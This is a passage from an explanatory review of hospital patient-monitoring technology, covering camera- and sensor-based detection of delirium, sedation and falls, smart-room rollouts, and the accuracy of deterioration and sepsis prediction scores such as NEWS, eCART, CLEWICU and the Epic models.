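Measurements of breathing are again less certain. The review *Advances in Patient Monitoring Systems for Prehospital and Resource-Limited Settings* describes a test in which 50 emergency patients wore a light-based sensor on the breastbone. Its readings agreed well overall with those of a standard bedside monitor, but it was significantly slower to register rapid changes in breathing. This delay is a serious fault in a device meant to detect deterioration, and an average over mostly stable patients would hide it.

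Patches usually fail by coming loose. Sweat, body hair and washing weaken the adhesive, and a half-attached electrode produces noise that software can mistake for an abnormal rhythm or a pause in breathing. Jorge and colleagues cite research in which poor sensor contact was the leading cause of false breathing alarms on patient monitors. They also cite a study of conventional contact monitors in which a significant proportion of ward patients refused to continue for the planned 72 hours. A small wireless patch is easier to tolerate, but patients still have to agree to wear it.

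Even a perfect sensor of pulse and breathing would supply only part of a NEWS score. At 01:00, the surgical patient's breathing and pulse accounted for 3 of his 5 points. The other 2 came from his blood oxygen and temperature, which most cameras, radar units and bed sensors on a ward do not measure. A score of 3 would not have required an urgent review, so a hospital that applied the NEWS rules to pulse and breathing alone could still have left him until 04:00.

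## What can cameras in hospital rooms tell from movement, posture and faces?

NEWS also scores whether the patient is fully awake and thinking clearly, which pulse and breathing sensors don't measure. New confusion alone requires hourly checks. Nurses look for confusion by talking to patients and watching how they behave. Software that analyses video could do some of the watching, and it might notice behaviour that NEWS doesn't score, such as repeated plucking at the sheets.

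Several visible changes can come before or along with deterioration. Patients who are short of oxygen often become restless. Delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness, can be the first obvious sign of an infection, particularly in old people. Someone struggling to breathe may sit up, lean forward and tense the neck muscles with each breath. A patient who stops moving may be asleep or may have had too much morphine. These changes can also have less serious causes, such as a patient being restless because they need the toilet.

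Much of the research is on delirium, partly because staff often overlook it. Raghu, Nalaie and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement*, cite estimates that routine intensive care misses up to 70% of cases, and research that links more severe delirium to a higher risk of death. They describe usual care as one assessment every 12 hours, but delirium can come and go between assessments.

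### From a picture to "patient alone"

The room cameras that hospitals buy mostly establish simpler facts, such as who is in the room and whether the patient is in bed. *Continuous patient monitoring with AI* (2025), a paper by staff of the Californian company LookDeep Health, explains how its system does this. The software analyses one picture a second, in five steps:

1. Find people, beds and chairs, and draw a box around each.
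2. Label each person as patient, staff or other.
3. Compare the picture with the previous one to measure how much is moving in the whole scene, on the bed and in a "safety zone" that the remote observer has drawn.
4. Apply simple rules. The patient counts as alone if the software finds fewer than two people on average and identifies a patient. Smoothing over five seconds stops one missed detection from changing the answer.
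5. Add up the answers, for example into the share of each hour that the patient spent alone or moving.

LookDeep ran the system in 11 hospitals of one US network, mainly for patients at high risk of falling. It has published the software's output for 387 of these patients, covering 1,466 patient-days. People labelled more than 40,000 pictures by hand to develop the software, and the company kept 10,000 of those for testing. It reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV into one number between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low. A general-purpose detector scored 0.41 at finding people in these rooms, while LookDeep's latest version scored 0.91. It also scored 0.98 at identifying the patient and 0.92 at judging whether the patient was alone.

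Those scores are for single pictures. To test the system over whole days, the company compared an older version's output with logs people made from blurred video of ten patients. The software was right about whether the patient was alone 84% of the time by day and 80% at night. Even software that always answered "alone" would be right 80% of the time at night if the patient really was alone for that much of it. Accuracy also varied a lot, and for one patient the software overestimated the time alone at night, when fewer staff are around to notice a problem.

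The study tested whether the software describes the room correctly and reports no results for deterioration. At 01:00 the system would have correctly reported that the surgical patient was in bed, alone and barely moving. With one picture a second, it could not have measured his pulse and could have followed his breathing only up to 30 breaths a minute, because measuring a rhythm takes at least two pictures per cycle.

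### Joints and facial muscles

Pose-estimation software marks the position of the shoulders, elbows, knees and other landmarks in each picture. The distances and angles between these points indicate whether someone is lying, sitting or standing, and changes in them over time show how much the person is moving. A box around each person does not give enough detail to distinguish a restless patient from a calm one.

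*Video-based detection of Delirium in hospitalized adults* (Mendu, Tesh and colleagues, 2026) used this method on ward patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. The software marked 22 points on the face and 13 on the body and limbs, then turned them into 58 measures, such as how often the patient blinked and where the hands were relative to the shoulders. It summarised each measure over the whole video in four ways, giving 232 numbers per patient video. A classifier learned to use these numbers to tell patients with delirium from those without it.

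The researchers had 109 videos of 50 patients, and the patient was delirious in 20 of the videos. The classifier detected delirium with an AUROC of 0.79, a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 78%. At those rates it would flag about 34 videos, 14 of them correctly, for a PPV of about 42%.

A ward camera would probably do worse. The researchers filmed from the foot of the bed while someone gave the patient a three-minute delirium test, so the videos showed patients responding to a person's questions. The software would get much less information from a patient alone in the dark. The team also left out 40 videos because the patients were wearing masks. The software that marks the points had trained on pictures of all 50 patients. An earlier version did worse on people it had not seen, and it was no better than a free general-purpose model at finding points on their faces.

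Researchers divide facial expressions into "action units", such as lowering the brow or tightening the eyelids, each produced by particular muscles. Certain combinations suggest pain, which matters for patients who can't speak because of a breathing tube. *AI-Enhanced Intensive Care Unit* (Nerella, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes software from a University of Florida group that first finds the face, then passes it to a second network that detects the action units. The group discarded training pictures that showed more than one face, since the extra faces probably belonged to relatives or staff.

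Camera monitoring is difficult in intensive care because tubes, tape and masks cover part of the face, the light changes, and patients turn away. The same group had found that software trained on faces filmed under controlled conditions was inadequate for ICU patients.

### The University of Florida studies

The Florida work began with a small pilot, reported in *The Intelligent ICU* (Davoudi, Malhotra and colleagues, 2018), which recruited 22 patients in a surgical ICU and compared four who were delirious throughout the study with eight who never were. The team recorded each patient for up to a week with a camera, a light sensor, a sound meter and motion sensors on the wrist, arm and ankle. The delirious patients turned their heads less, showed less expression and moved their wrists more. At night, their rooms were louder and brighter and they had more visits from staff and others, but they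 had fewer visits by day.

The pilot showed that the equipment could work in an ICU. Its software recognised lying down correctly 94.5% of the time and standing 83.8%. The differences between the four delirious patients and the eight others are much less certain, because the groups were small and the researchers had not accounted for sedatives and painkillers, which affect both movement and expression. All four delirious patients had the agitated form, so the pilot offers no evidence about quiet delirium, which staff can easily mistake for sleep.

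The group then built the system that Nerella and colleagues describe. It used six mobile carts, each with a camera that could zoom in on the face, a depth camera that covered the room, and sensors for light and noise. Patients also wore motion and muscle sensors. A dashboard showed the severity of the patient's illness, delirium risk, pain and mobility, along with the noise and light in the room. The dashboard also drew on hospital records. For example, the software used more than 300 variables from those records to estimate the state of the patient's brain.

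*Leveraging Computer Vision in the Intensive Care Unit (ICU)* (Siegel, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether a camera can detect deterioration. The researchers used depth video of 44 patients and classed a patient as unstable during any period with a ventilator, continuous dialysis, drugs to support blood pressure or a very large blood transfusion. The software counted an average of 1.68 people in the room when patients were unstable and 1.52 when they were stable. Unstable patients also spent more of their time in bed (95% against 89%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

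The difference in visitors was statistically clear, but it is little use as a warning. The video came from the same periods as the instability, and the difference most likely arose because staff gather around patients who are already very ill. A camera that counts staff would therefore detect the response to deterioration. The software was also worse at recognising people lying in bed than people standing, because blankets hid their outlines.

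In the group's most recent study, *Risk Stratification for ICU Delirium using Pervasive Ambient Sensing Information*, Zhang, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2026) recorded light and noise in patients' rooms, without a camera, for up to seven days. They used these recordings to predict delirium over periods of 1 to 28 days afterwards. The study covered 309 patients in nine ICUs. The researchers trained their software on 247 patients and tested it on the other 62. The best model had an AUROC of 0.80, whether it used sound alone or sound and light together. Loud days were the strongest sign of later delirium.

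The paper's text gives no confidence interval for the 0.80. If half of the 62 test patients became delirious, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.91, so the true accuracy could be mediocre or excellent. The figure for sound alone is for the 28-day prediction period, which scored highest of the ten the researchers tried.

Noise could predict delirium because it ruins sleep, or because sicker patients have more machines, alarms and visitors. Either would be fine for a warning system. But the software may also have used length of stay. Recording stopped when a patient left intensive care, and the researchers filled the remaining days with zeros, so the number of zeros depended on how long the patient stayed. Patients who stay longer are more likely to become delirious. The listed reasons for excluding patients also don't include delirium during the recording, so some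 of the predictions may have been about patients who were already delirious.

Zhang and colleagues want to combine such signals with other data, and they cite MANGO (2024), their group's model, which uses several types of data to estimate how ill ICU patients are. That is closer to predicting deterioration than anything a camera or microphone does alone, but such a model also needs to be tested for how much the room sensors improve on estimates made from the patient's record alone.

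In a larger delirium study at the Mayo Clinic, Raghu and colleagues plan to film 400 ICU patients around the clock and had enrolled 150 by March 2025. Researchers assess each patient for delirium up to four times a day and ask the nurse how worried they are, using a scale the clinic developed to catch deterioration early. This could show whether video analysis can detect problems before the nurse does. The study excludes people with acute brain injuries, alcohol withdrawal or drug overdoses because their behaviour resembles delirium. Ordinary ICUs treat such patients, so the system may be less accurate there. The group also plans a randomised pilot with 30 patients, mainly to test whether staff and families find the system usable.

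### Newborns who move less

Newborns can't answer questions, so doctors depend even more on watching them. In *Detection of neurologic changes in critically ill infants using deep learning*, Gleason, Richter and colleagues (2024) analysed 282,301 minutes of video of 115 infants at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, taken during electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. The software tracked 14 points on the body and used their movement to estimate whether the infant was sedated and whether the EEG showed cerebral dysfunction (abnormal brain function). Infants moved less in both conditions.

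| | AUROC, new video of infants the software had trained on | AUROC, infants it had never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Cerebral dysfunction | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The second column matters more, because a hospital would use the software on new patients. The AUROC for cerebral dysfunction is much lower in that column, which suggests that the software had partly learned how particular infants move. An AUROC of 0.76 still indicates that movement carries information about the brain. But the infants all came from one hospital, and doctors had already been concerned enough to order an EEG. The software also recognised a condition that was already present and did not predict a later one. HospiMedica's *AI Detects Serious Neurologic Changes in NICU Infants Using Only Video Data* (2024) reports that the team plans to test the software in other units and then in clinical trials.

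This may be the most useful of the movement studies for a ward, because oversedation is a common danger after surgery and is easy to confuse with sleep. However, adults under blankets are harder to track than infants, and an adult lying still at 01:00 is usually just asleep.

### What hospitals have installed

Hospitals are installing cameras in large numbers, mostly for purposes other than detecting deterioration. The American Hospital Association's *Why Health Systems Are Increasingly Investing in Smart Rooms* calls AdventHealth's programme the largest so far. The Florida-based hospital system plans to equip more than 13,000 rooms in 57 hospitals by the end of 2026. It had finished slightly more than half by July, according to Southwick's *AdventHealth designs smart rooms for hospitals* (2026). Each room has two cameras, a digital whiteboard and a screen outside the door. Staff use the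 cameras for video calls with specialists, interpreters, pharmacists and relatives.

AdventHealth doesn't mention detecting deterioration in its own account of the rooms. Its privacy rules would also make detection difficult. The cameras are off by default, so they can't be used to detect a patient deteriorating at night unless someone has already turned one on. Staff ask the patient before turning on a camera, and the system doesn't record the calls.

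UChicago Medicine in Illinois signed a similar agreement in 2026 with Artisight, a company that combines cameras, voice recognition and location tracking. Fierce Healthcare's *UChicago Medicine, Artisight partner on system-wide rollout of smart hospital platform* reports more than 1,800 devices, a figure that appeared in some headlines as 1,800 rooms. The devices will go into patient rooms, operating rooms, recovery areas and a cancer centre due to open in April 2027. In Healthcare Innovation's *UChicago Medicine Rolling Out Smart Hospital Platform System-Wide*, UChicago Medicine's chief information officer, Yeman Collier, lists operating rooms, virtual nursing and falls as the first three uses. Collier also says the hospital did no pilot before committing to the whole system.

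### Falls

Many hospitals focus first on falls because they are common, costly and easy to count. Advisory Board (2017), a healthcare research firm, reports that 30% to 50% of hospital falls cause an injury and cites a study in which such falls added 6.3 days to a stay. According to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that sells fall-prevention services, the US government began collecting figures on falls with serious injury in January 2026, and these figures will affect payments to many hospitals from 2027.

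Depth sensors monitored patients for falls on two medical wards from 2014 (Potter, Allen and colleagues, 2017). Current systems are meant to prompt help before a patient stands up. AONL, an organisation for nurse leaders, reports that cameras at MetroHealth in Cleveland notify a technician when an at-risk patient tries to leave the bed. The technician then talks to the patient through the system or calls a nurse. UChicago Medicine has so far relied on people to do the monitoring too, with one observer watching 12 video feeds, but it hopes to automate that work.

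Emory Healthcare in Atlanta uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It announced that it had equipped 32 rooms on one hospital floor (Emory Healthcare, 2025). The system, made by VirtuSense, recognises movements that often precede getting up. It alerts staff up to 30 seconds before a fall and plays a recorded message asking the patient to stay in bed. Emory Healthcare planned to extend the system to eight units that year and to expand it further depending on the results.

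Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that a pilot unit had fewer falls and fewer falls with injury after it began using the alerts, and that Emory then introduced the system at five more hospitals. The article gives no fall rates. Emory ran the pilot as a quality-improvement project in a single unit, so the improvement could have come from the sensor, the new routines around it or chance. Chance is a serious possibility because one unit has few falls. With 32 beds and an assumed 3 falls per 1,000 patient-days, a unit would expect about 17 falls in six months. A drop from 17 to 10 in the next six months would not be unusual even if nothing had changed.

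Vendors' figures are more dramatic. *UChicago Medicine Partners with Artisight to Deploy Smart Hospital Platform* (Pennic, 2026) repeats a claim that earlier installations of Artisight's system cut fall rates by 78%. That figure can't be assessed without the number of falls and a comparison group. It's plausible that fall alerts help, especially when staff are close enough to arrive within half a minute, but the Emory pilot and the Artisight claim are weak evidence for it.

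### Virtual nursing and pressure injuries

In virtual nursing, a nurse handles tasks such as admission questions and discharge instructions by video call, so the benefit doesn't depend on software interpreting the picture. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, reports that 95.3% of nurses found its programme at least somewhat helpful, and that calls averaged 13 minutes, compared with 45 for the traditional bedside process. The two times may not cover the same work, since bedside nurses still do whatever requires touching the patient. Still, this is the right kind of evidence for a programme meant to save time.

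Pressure injuries are sores that develop when someone lies too long in one position. A camera could in principle notice that a patient has not turned over for hours, which is easier than recognising delirium. LookDeep's paper mentions this as a possible use, and AONL reports a MetroHealth nursing executive's prediction that smart rooms will detect such sores, but neither provides results.

### Deterioration

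The LookDeep study and the published accounts of the AdventHealth, UChicago and Emory systems contain no results on predicting deterioration. The research systems have mostly recognised conditions already present, such as delirium or sedation. The Florida sound study tested prediction of later delirium, but not of events such as intubation or cardiac arrest. None of the Florida, Massachusetts General or Mount Sinai studies tested whether video can detect laboured breathing.

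A camera that watches for falls might still catch some deteriorating patients by accident. Someone who has slept quietly for two nights and suddenly tries to climb out of bed may be confused because of an infection or a lack of oxygen. The software would treat this as a risk of falling, and the technician or nurse would have to wonder why the patient was getting up for anyone to check his vital signs.

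Artisight's chief executive, Andrew Gostine, argues that room sensors can help indirectly, by getting information into the patient's record sooner. He told Healthcare Innovation that nurses' assessments took an average of 127 minutes to reach the record, and that such delays hinder the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into widely used record software. He also said that a two-hour delay raises a patient's risk of death by about 12%. His company sells the sensors, and the interview cites no published study for these claims. But his underlying point is sound, because an algorithm that reads the record can't respond to a measurement that nobody has entered yet.

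## How do algorithms turn patient data into a warning, and how accurate are the warnings?

Most deterioration predictors that hospitals use rely on electronic records and bedside monitors, not video. To build a predictor, developers need data from past patients whose outcomes are known. Hospitals have such records for millions of patients, but no comparable archive of room video exists.

eCART, a score for ward patients sold by the San Francisco company AgileMD, recalculates a patient's risk when someone documents a vital sign. It ignores readings streamed from a monitor or other device until a health professional confirms them, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary republished by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. Even an accurate camera above the surgical patient's bed would therefore not have updated his score unless someone had confirmed its readings.

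### Building a predictor

Developers start by choosing an event to predict and finding it in old records. For eCART, the event is death or transfer from a ward to intensive care. Both are easy to find in a record, but a transfer depends on a doctor's decision. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) relied less on what doctors had done. They looked for ICU patients whose average blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg, or oxygen saturation below 90%, for more than a minute. Two specialists then judged from the record whether each episode called for treatment, and a third settled disagreements. About a quarter of the 4,608 events they found at a hospital in Guangzhou had no documented treatment, so a search for treatments alone would have missed them.

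The next choice is the prediction window, or how far ahead the system predicts. eCART uses a 24-hour window. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) supports a window of that length for wards, reporting that abnormal signs are often present about 24 hours before a transfer or death. A longer window gives staff more time, but early signs are weaker. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the window from one hour to five, PPV at an outside hospital fell from 73% to 54%. The lead time, or how long before the event an alert comes, can be much shorter than the window. Their final system had a three-hour window, but its first correct alert came a median of only 20 minutes before the event.

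Developers then turn the raw data into features, the numbers the model uses. The latest pulse is one feature, and its average, variability and trend over the past 15 minutes are others. Wang and colleagues made 40 features from four vital signs. eCART uses dozens, including the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*). Laboratory results can show failing organs before the vital signs do, but they may arrive many hours apart. Adding laboratory and demographic data to one of Wang's models raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86. Software can also extract features from written notes. A nurse's comment that a patient "isn't right" may predict deterioration well, but a warning based on it would come after the nurse had noticed the problem.

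Every patient record has gaps. A developer can carry the last value forward, fill in a typical value or use a model that accepts blanks. Wang and colleagues filled gaps of up to three hours with the average of the hour before. That is reasonable for a brief loss of signal, but if a sensor fell off just as the patient began to deteriorate, the filled-in values would still look stable. Whether a value is missing can also be informative. Doctors order a lactate test mainly when they are worried, so the presence of a result suggests that the patient is ill.

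Developers fit the model by adjusting it to separate, as well as possible, the data that preceded events from the data that did not. They then test it on other patients, preferably at another hospital. No patient's data must be used for both fitting and testing, because a model can otherwise learn to recognise individuals, as the Mount Sinai software for newborns apparently did.

Finally, the developer or hospital sets the score threshold for an alert and decides how to handle repeat alerts. AgileMD scales its eCART scores so that a 97 is higher than about 97% of the scores from patients who did not deteriorate within 24 hours. The default thresholds are 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. A patient's score may stay above a threshold for hours, so without a rule for silencing repeats, the system would keep alerting staff to the same problem.

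The PPV also depends on how researchers count repeated alerts. Wang and colleagues report a PPV above 70%, far higher than those of the other systems in this section. But their system could give an alert every minute, and the published rates imply roughly 13 correct alerts and 5 false ones for each event it caught. Repeated correct alerts just before an event raise the PPV but add no benefit beyond the first alert. The system also caught only 1,045 of the outside hospital's 2,529 events.

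### From a fixed limit to machine learning

The simplest warning goes off when one measurement crosses a fixed limit, as on a bedside monitor. With a pulse limit of 120, the surgical patient would not have set off an alarm even at 04:00, when his pulse was 114 and he was seriously ill. A limit of 100 would have caught him at 01:00, but it would also have set off alarms for many patients who were anxious or in pain.

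A rule-based score such as NEWS can flag a patient who has no single alarming measurement. Experts chose the points it gives each measurement from clinical experience, not by fitting them to data, which makes the score easy to check and to use anywhere. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026) reports that NHS England now requires the 2017 version, NEWS2, in acute hospitals and ambulance services. Some researchers still prefer to call for help based on single signs. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* argues that this approach outperforms NEWS, partly because it has a lower threshold for calling for help. A lower threshold also tends to cause more false alerts.

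A regression learns the weights from past patients. Logistic regression, the usual kind, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. An invented model with two features might be:

L = −10 + 0.15 × breaths per minute + 0.04 × pulse

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

| Time | Breaths per minute | Pulse | L | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 16 | 92 | −3.92 | 1.9% |
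| 01:00 | 21 | 104 | −2.69 | 6.4% |
| 04:00 | 24 | 114 | −1.84 | 13.7% |

A simple regression's risk estimate rises smoothly, without the jumps of NEWS. But the regression gives each extra breath per minute the same weight whatever the patient's blood pressure or age, unless the developer adds a term for the combination.

The best-known regression of this kind is the Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic Systems builds into its electronic record software. That software covered 48% of US acute-care beds in 2022. Edelson and colleagues call the index the most widely available AI early warning score and note that no study of its development has been published or peer-reviewed. Outside researchers can test the index's predictions but can't check how Epic arrived at them.

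eCART uses gradient boosting, a form of machine learning. The software builds a small decision tree, which might ask whether the breathing rate is above 22 and then whether the blood pressure has fallen since yesterday. It builds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, then a third, and so on, and adds up their outputs. Such a model can learn that a fast pulse matters more when blood pressure is falling. It can also learn that an abnormal value is less worrying in someone who has had it for days, which matters on wards full of patients with chronic heart or kidney disease. The drawback is that nobody can follow hundreds of trees at the bedside.

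Wang and colleagues tried to make a model of this general type readable. They extracted 3,198 if-then rules from a large set of decision trees, such as "blood pressure is falling and pulse is rising", with a cut-off for each trend. They used statistics and clinicians' judgement to reduce the rules to 180. The shorter list was more accurate at the outside hospital than the original model, with an F1 score of 0.53 against 0.46, but it gave warnings later than the original model, which had a median lead time of 30 minutes.

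### CLEWICU

CLEWICU, made by the Israeli company CLEW Medical, is for staff in an ICU or a tele-ICU hub. It combines vital signs, laboratory results, medication records and nurses' assessments, and refreshes its display every minute. The original version predicted whether a patient would be intubated in the next eight hours, and whether they would start drugs to support blood pressure or the heart in that time. CLEWICU sorts patients into risk categories and does not show a numerical score.

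According to CLEW Medical's instruction manual, *CLEWICU* (2020), the software gives no alerts in the first six hours of an ICU stay, no intubation alerts for 12 hours after a breathing tube comes out, and no blood-pressure alerts for six hours after staff stop blood-pressure drugs. These pauses avoid alerts about problems that staff are probably watching already, but patients can relapse during those hours. A user can remove an alert from the shared list for four hours, although the patient stays marked in red on the unit overview. If no vital signs arrive for more than an hour, the software can't calculate a risk and greys the patient out.

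FDA authorised CLEWICU for emergency use in May 2020, when COVID-19 patients were filling intensive care units. CLEW Medical had developed the models on records from seven ICUs in Massachusetts and tested them on records from seven in North Carolina. FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020) states that none of the patients in either set had COVID-19. It also warns that the software may miss sudden events, such as a blood clot in the lungs, because the software works from trends.

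CLEW Medical soon had to correct its results. When the authorisation came out, MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported a PPV of 5.5% for intubation and 19% for unstable circulation. On 2 June the company asked to change the tables, and FDA (2020) agreed in a letter of 30 June. The letter contains no figures, but the fact sheet of 15 June and the revised manual both give 4.7% and 18.5%, so these are probably the corrected values.

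| Version and test data | Event predicted | Sensitivity | PPV | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 emergency authorisation | Intubation | 53.7% | 4.7% | 20 |
| 2020 emergency authorisation | Start of blood-pressure support | 56.9% | 18.5% | 4.4 |
| 2021 clearance | Start of blood-pressure support | 60.6% | 22.3% | 3.5 |
| 2024 clearance, Massachusetts records | Start of blood-pressure support | 63% | 12% | 7.3 |
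| 2024 clearance, MIMIC-III records | Start of blood-pressure support | 69% | 10% | 9 |

Assuming one correct alert per event caught, for every 100 intubations the 2020 version would have caught 54 and given about 1,090 false alerts. For every 100 patients who started blood-pressure support, it would have caught 57 and given about 250 false alerts. The intubation figures are imprecise because, judging by the published confidence interval, the test included only about 54 intubations. The true sensitivity for intubation could be as low as 40%.

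Correct alerts came a median of 3.9 hours before intubation and 3.7 hours before blood-pressure support. That is long enough to examine the patient, change the treatment or prepare for intubation without rushing.

CLEW Medical also tested what happens when a hospital supplies less data. Cutting the inputs from 80 to 50 made almost no difference. With only 26, sensitivity for blood-pressure support fell from 57% to 27%, but PPV rose from 18.5% to 35.8%. The software gave about a quarter as many alerts, presumably for the most obvious cases. A hospital that looked only at PPV could mistake the effect of a poor data connection for an improvement in the software.

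FDA granted ordinary clearance on 9 January 2021, but only for predicting unstable circulation. The clearance did not cover respiratory failure, which was the weaker prediction and had seemed most relevant to COVID-19. The cleared version also identifies patients at low risk, which could help a tele-ICU nurse decide whom to check last. According to the clearance summary republished by Innolitics, it identified only 21% of the low-risk patients and wrongly labelled about 4% of the others as low risk.

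A second clearance, in January 2024, covered a version with fewer inputs (50) and extended use to other critical-care areas, such as recovery rooms, step-down units and the resuscitation areas of emergency departments. It still does not cover respiratory failure. The company tested the new version on 6,534 stays from Massachusetts and 5,069 from MIMIC-III, a public research database from a Boston hospital. Both sets of records came from critical care in general, so the test doesn't show how well the version works in each new area. The PPV was about half that of the 2021 version. Blood-pressure support may have been less common in these records, or the new threshold may have been lower. The smaller number of inputs probably wasn't the main cause, since reducing them had made little difference in 2020.

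The results met the company's targets of 60% sensitivity and a 10% PPV, according to the summary republished by Innolitics. At a PPV of 10%, there are nine false alerts for every correct one, which may be tolerable if a remote nurse can check an alert in a minute but would be much harder to accept if each alert sent a doctor to the bedside. All of these tests used old records, so they can't show whether the alerts help patients.

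### Six scores on the same patients

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. They tested how well each score predicted whether a patient would die on a ward or be transferred to intensive care within 24 hours. One of these events occurred in 4.6% of stays.

The comparison covered eCART, the Epic index, NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS (an older rule-based score) and the Rothman Index (another commercial score). The researchers chose each score's high-risk threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS score of 7, about 98.5%. The table's last column covers whole hospital stays, while the sensitivity and PPV are for single scores.

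| Score | AUROC | Sensitivity at high-risk threshold | PPV at high-risk threshold | Deteriorating patients flagged at any time before the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 42.5% | 23.3% | 76% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 30.5% | 15.8% | 65% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 31.5% | 19.1% | 67% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 27.9% | 16.6% | 48% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 24.2% | 14.5% | 54% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 27.6% | 16.9% | 65% |

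(The paper's summary box gives NEWS an AUROC of 0.831, but in the full results that figure belongs to NEWS2.)

eCART was clearly the most accurate, and a sum that a nurse can do on paper beat the Epic index. The practical difference is larger than the AUROCs suggest. At the lower, moderate-risk threshold, eCART and NEWS each flagged about 84% of the patients who deteriorated. But eCART did so by flagging 20% of all stays, while NEWS flagged 32%. That is about four patients flagged unnecessarily for each one who deteriorated with eCART, and seven with NEWS. The Epic index needed nearly eight and caught slightly fewer.

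The figures for whole stays make every score look more accurate than it is, because they count any alert before the event, even one given days earlier for a different problem. The median lead time at the high-risk threshold was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic index and 0 for the Rothman Index, but the researchers counted every event that a score missed as zero hours. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the events, so its median had to be zero however early its correct alerts came.

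Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from eCART, and Edelson owns shares in AgileMD. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from the records, but the Epic and Rothman scores had been running live, and staff could see them. If a live alert helped staff prevent a transfer, it would have counted as a false alarm. This effect was probably small, because the results were similar at hospitals that sent these alerts to nurses' phones and at hospitals that did not.

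The Epic index's ranking below NEWS is less settled than eCART's lead. Edelson and colleagues cite studies from the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University in which the Epic index appeared to outperform NEWS. Those studies defined deterioration differently. Vanderbilt counted calls to the rapid response team, and staff who could see a high Epic score may have been more likely to call the team.

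*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) found a similar gap in a much larger set of records, with an AUROC of 0.834 for eCARTv5, 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS. An earlier version of eCART reached 0.775, so a commercial score does not always beat NEWS by much. The study did not include the Epic index or the Rothman Index. Its records appear to be the ones AgileMD submitted to FDA, so it is not an independent check.

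eCART scored 0.834 in one study and 0.895 in the other largely, it seems, because of how the researchers counted. The 2025 study used all 133 million scores. Edelson and colleagues repeatedly drew one random score from each stay, which stops patients with long stays and persistently abnormal measurements from dominating the result. PPV is just as sensitive to such choices. It was 9.0% at an eCART threshold of 93 in the 2025 study and 17.3% at a threshold of 94 in New Haven, although deterioration was about equally common in both. A hospital choosing a score should compare figures only within one study.

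### Learning the doctors' suspicions

A model can predict well but be useless to doctors if its predictions depend on what they already suspect. For example, when a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, a model that takes these orders as inputs will raise the patient's risk score. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the score looks like an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

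*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, a separate product from the Epic Deterioration Index. The model is a logistic regression that recalculates a patient's risk every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, and patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of them. In 85% of those cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers measured the model's accuracy several times, each time using only scores from before a different point.

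| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | – | 5.9% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the one that matters for an early warning, the model did no better than picking patients at random. Its PPV of 5% was about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis.

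These results are AUROCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.53, but sources often present them misleadingly as percentages of patients. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) states that the model gave higher risk scores to 53% of patients who got sepsis when it had only data from before the blood culture. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that it identified 87%, then 63%, then 53% of cases. An AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than chance, whereas a system that caught 53% of sepsis cases before doctors suspected anything could be valuable.

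Predicting earlier is harder for any model, so copying doctors explains only part of the fall in accuracy. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's larger drop is evidence that it depended partly on what doctors had already done, and the researchers suspect that its use of antibiotics as an input was the cause. But the simple model did little better than chance before the first order, which suggests that the record often contains little sign of sepsis before a doctor acts. Better or more frequent measurements might then help more than a better algorithm.

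The study's method may explain why the AUROC was below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The analysis used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off. Patients with sepsis often reached the cut-off within hours, while many others had days to reach a high score. The study also covers only one hospital and the version of the model in use at the time.

General deterioration scores may have the same weakness. eCART gives the most weight to whether the patient needs extra oxygen, and NEWS adds 2 points for it. Extra oxygen is a good sign of severe illness, but patients receive it only after someone decides to give it. If a nurse put the surgical patient on oxygen at 04:00, his score would rise just after she had recognised the problem. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge not knowing whether any of their six scores detects deterioration that staff have not already noticed. To find out,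 researchers would need to repeat the Michigan test for those scores and count only alerts that came before staff responded.

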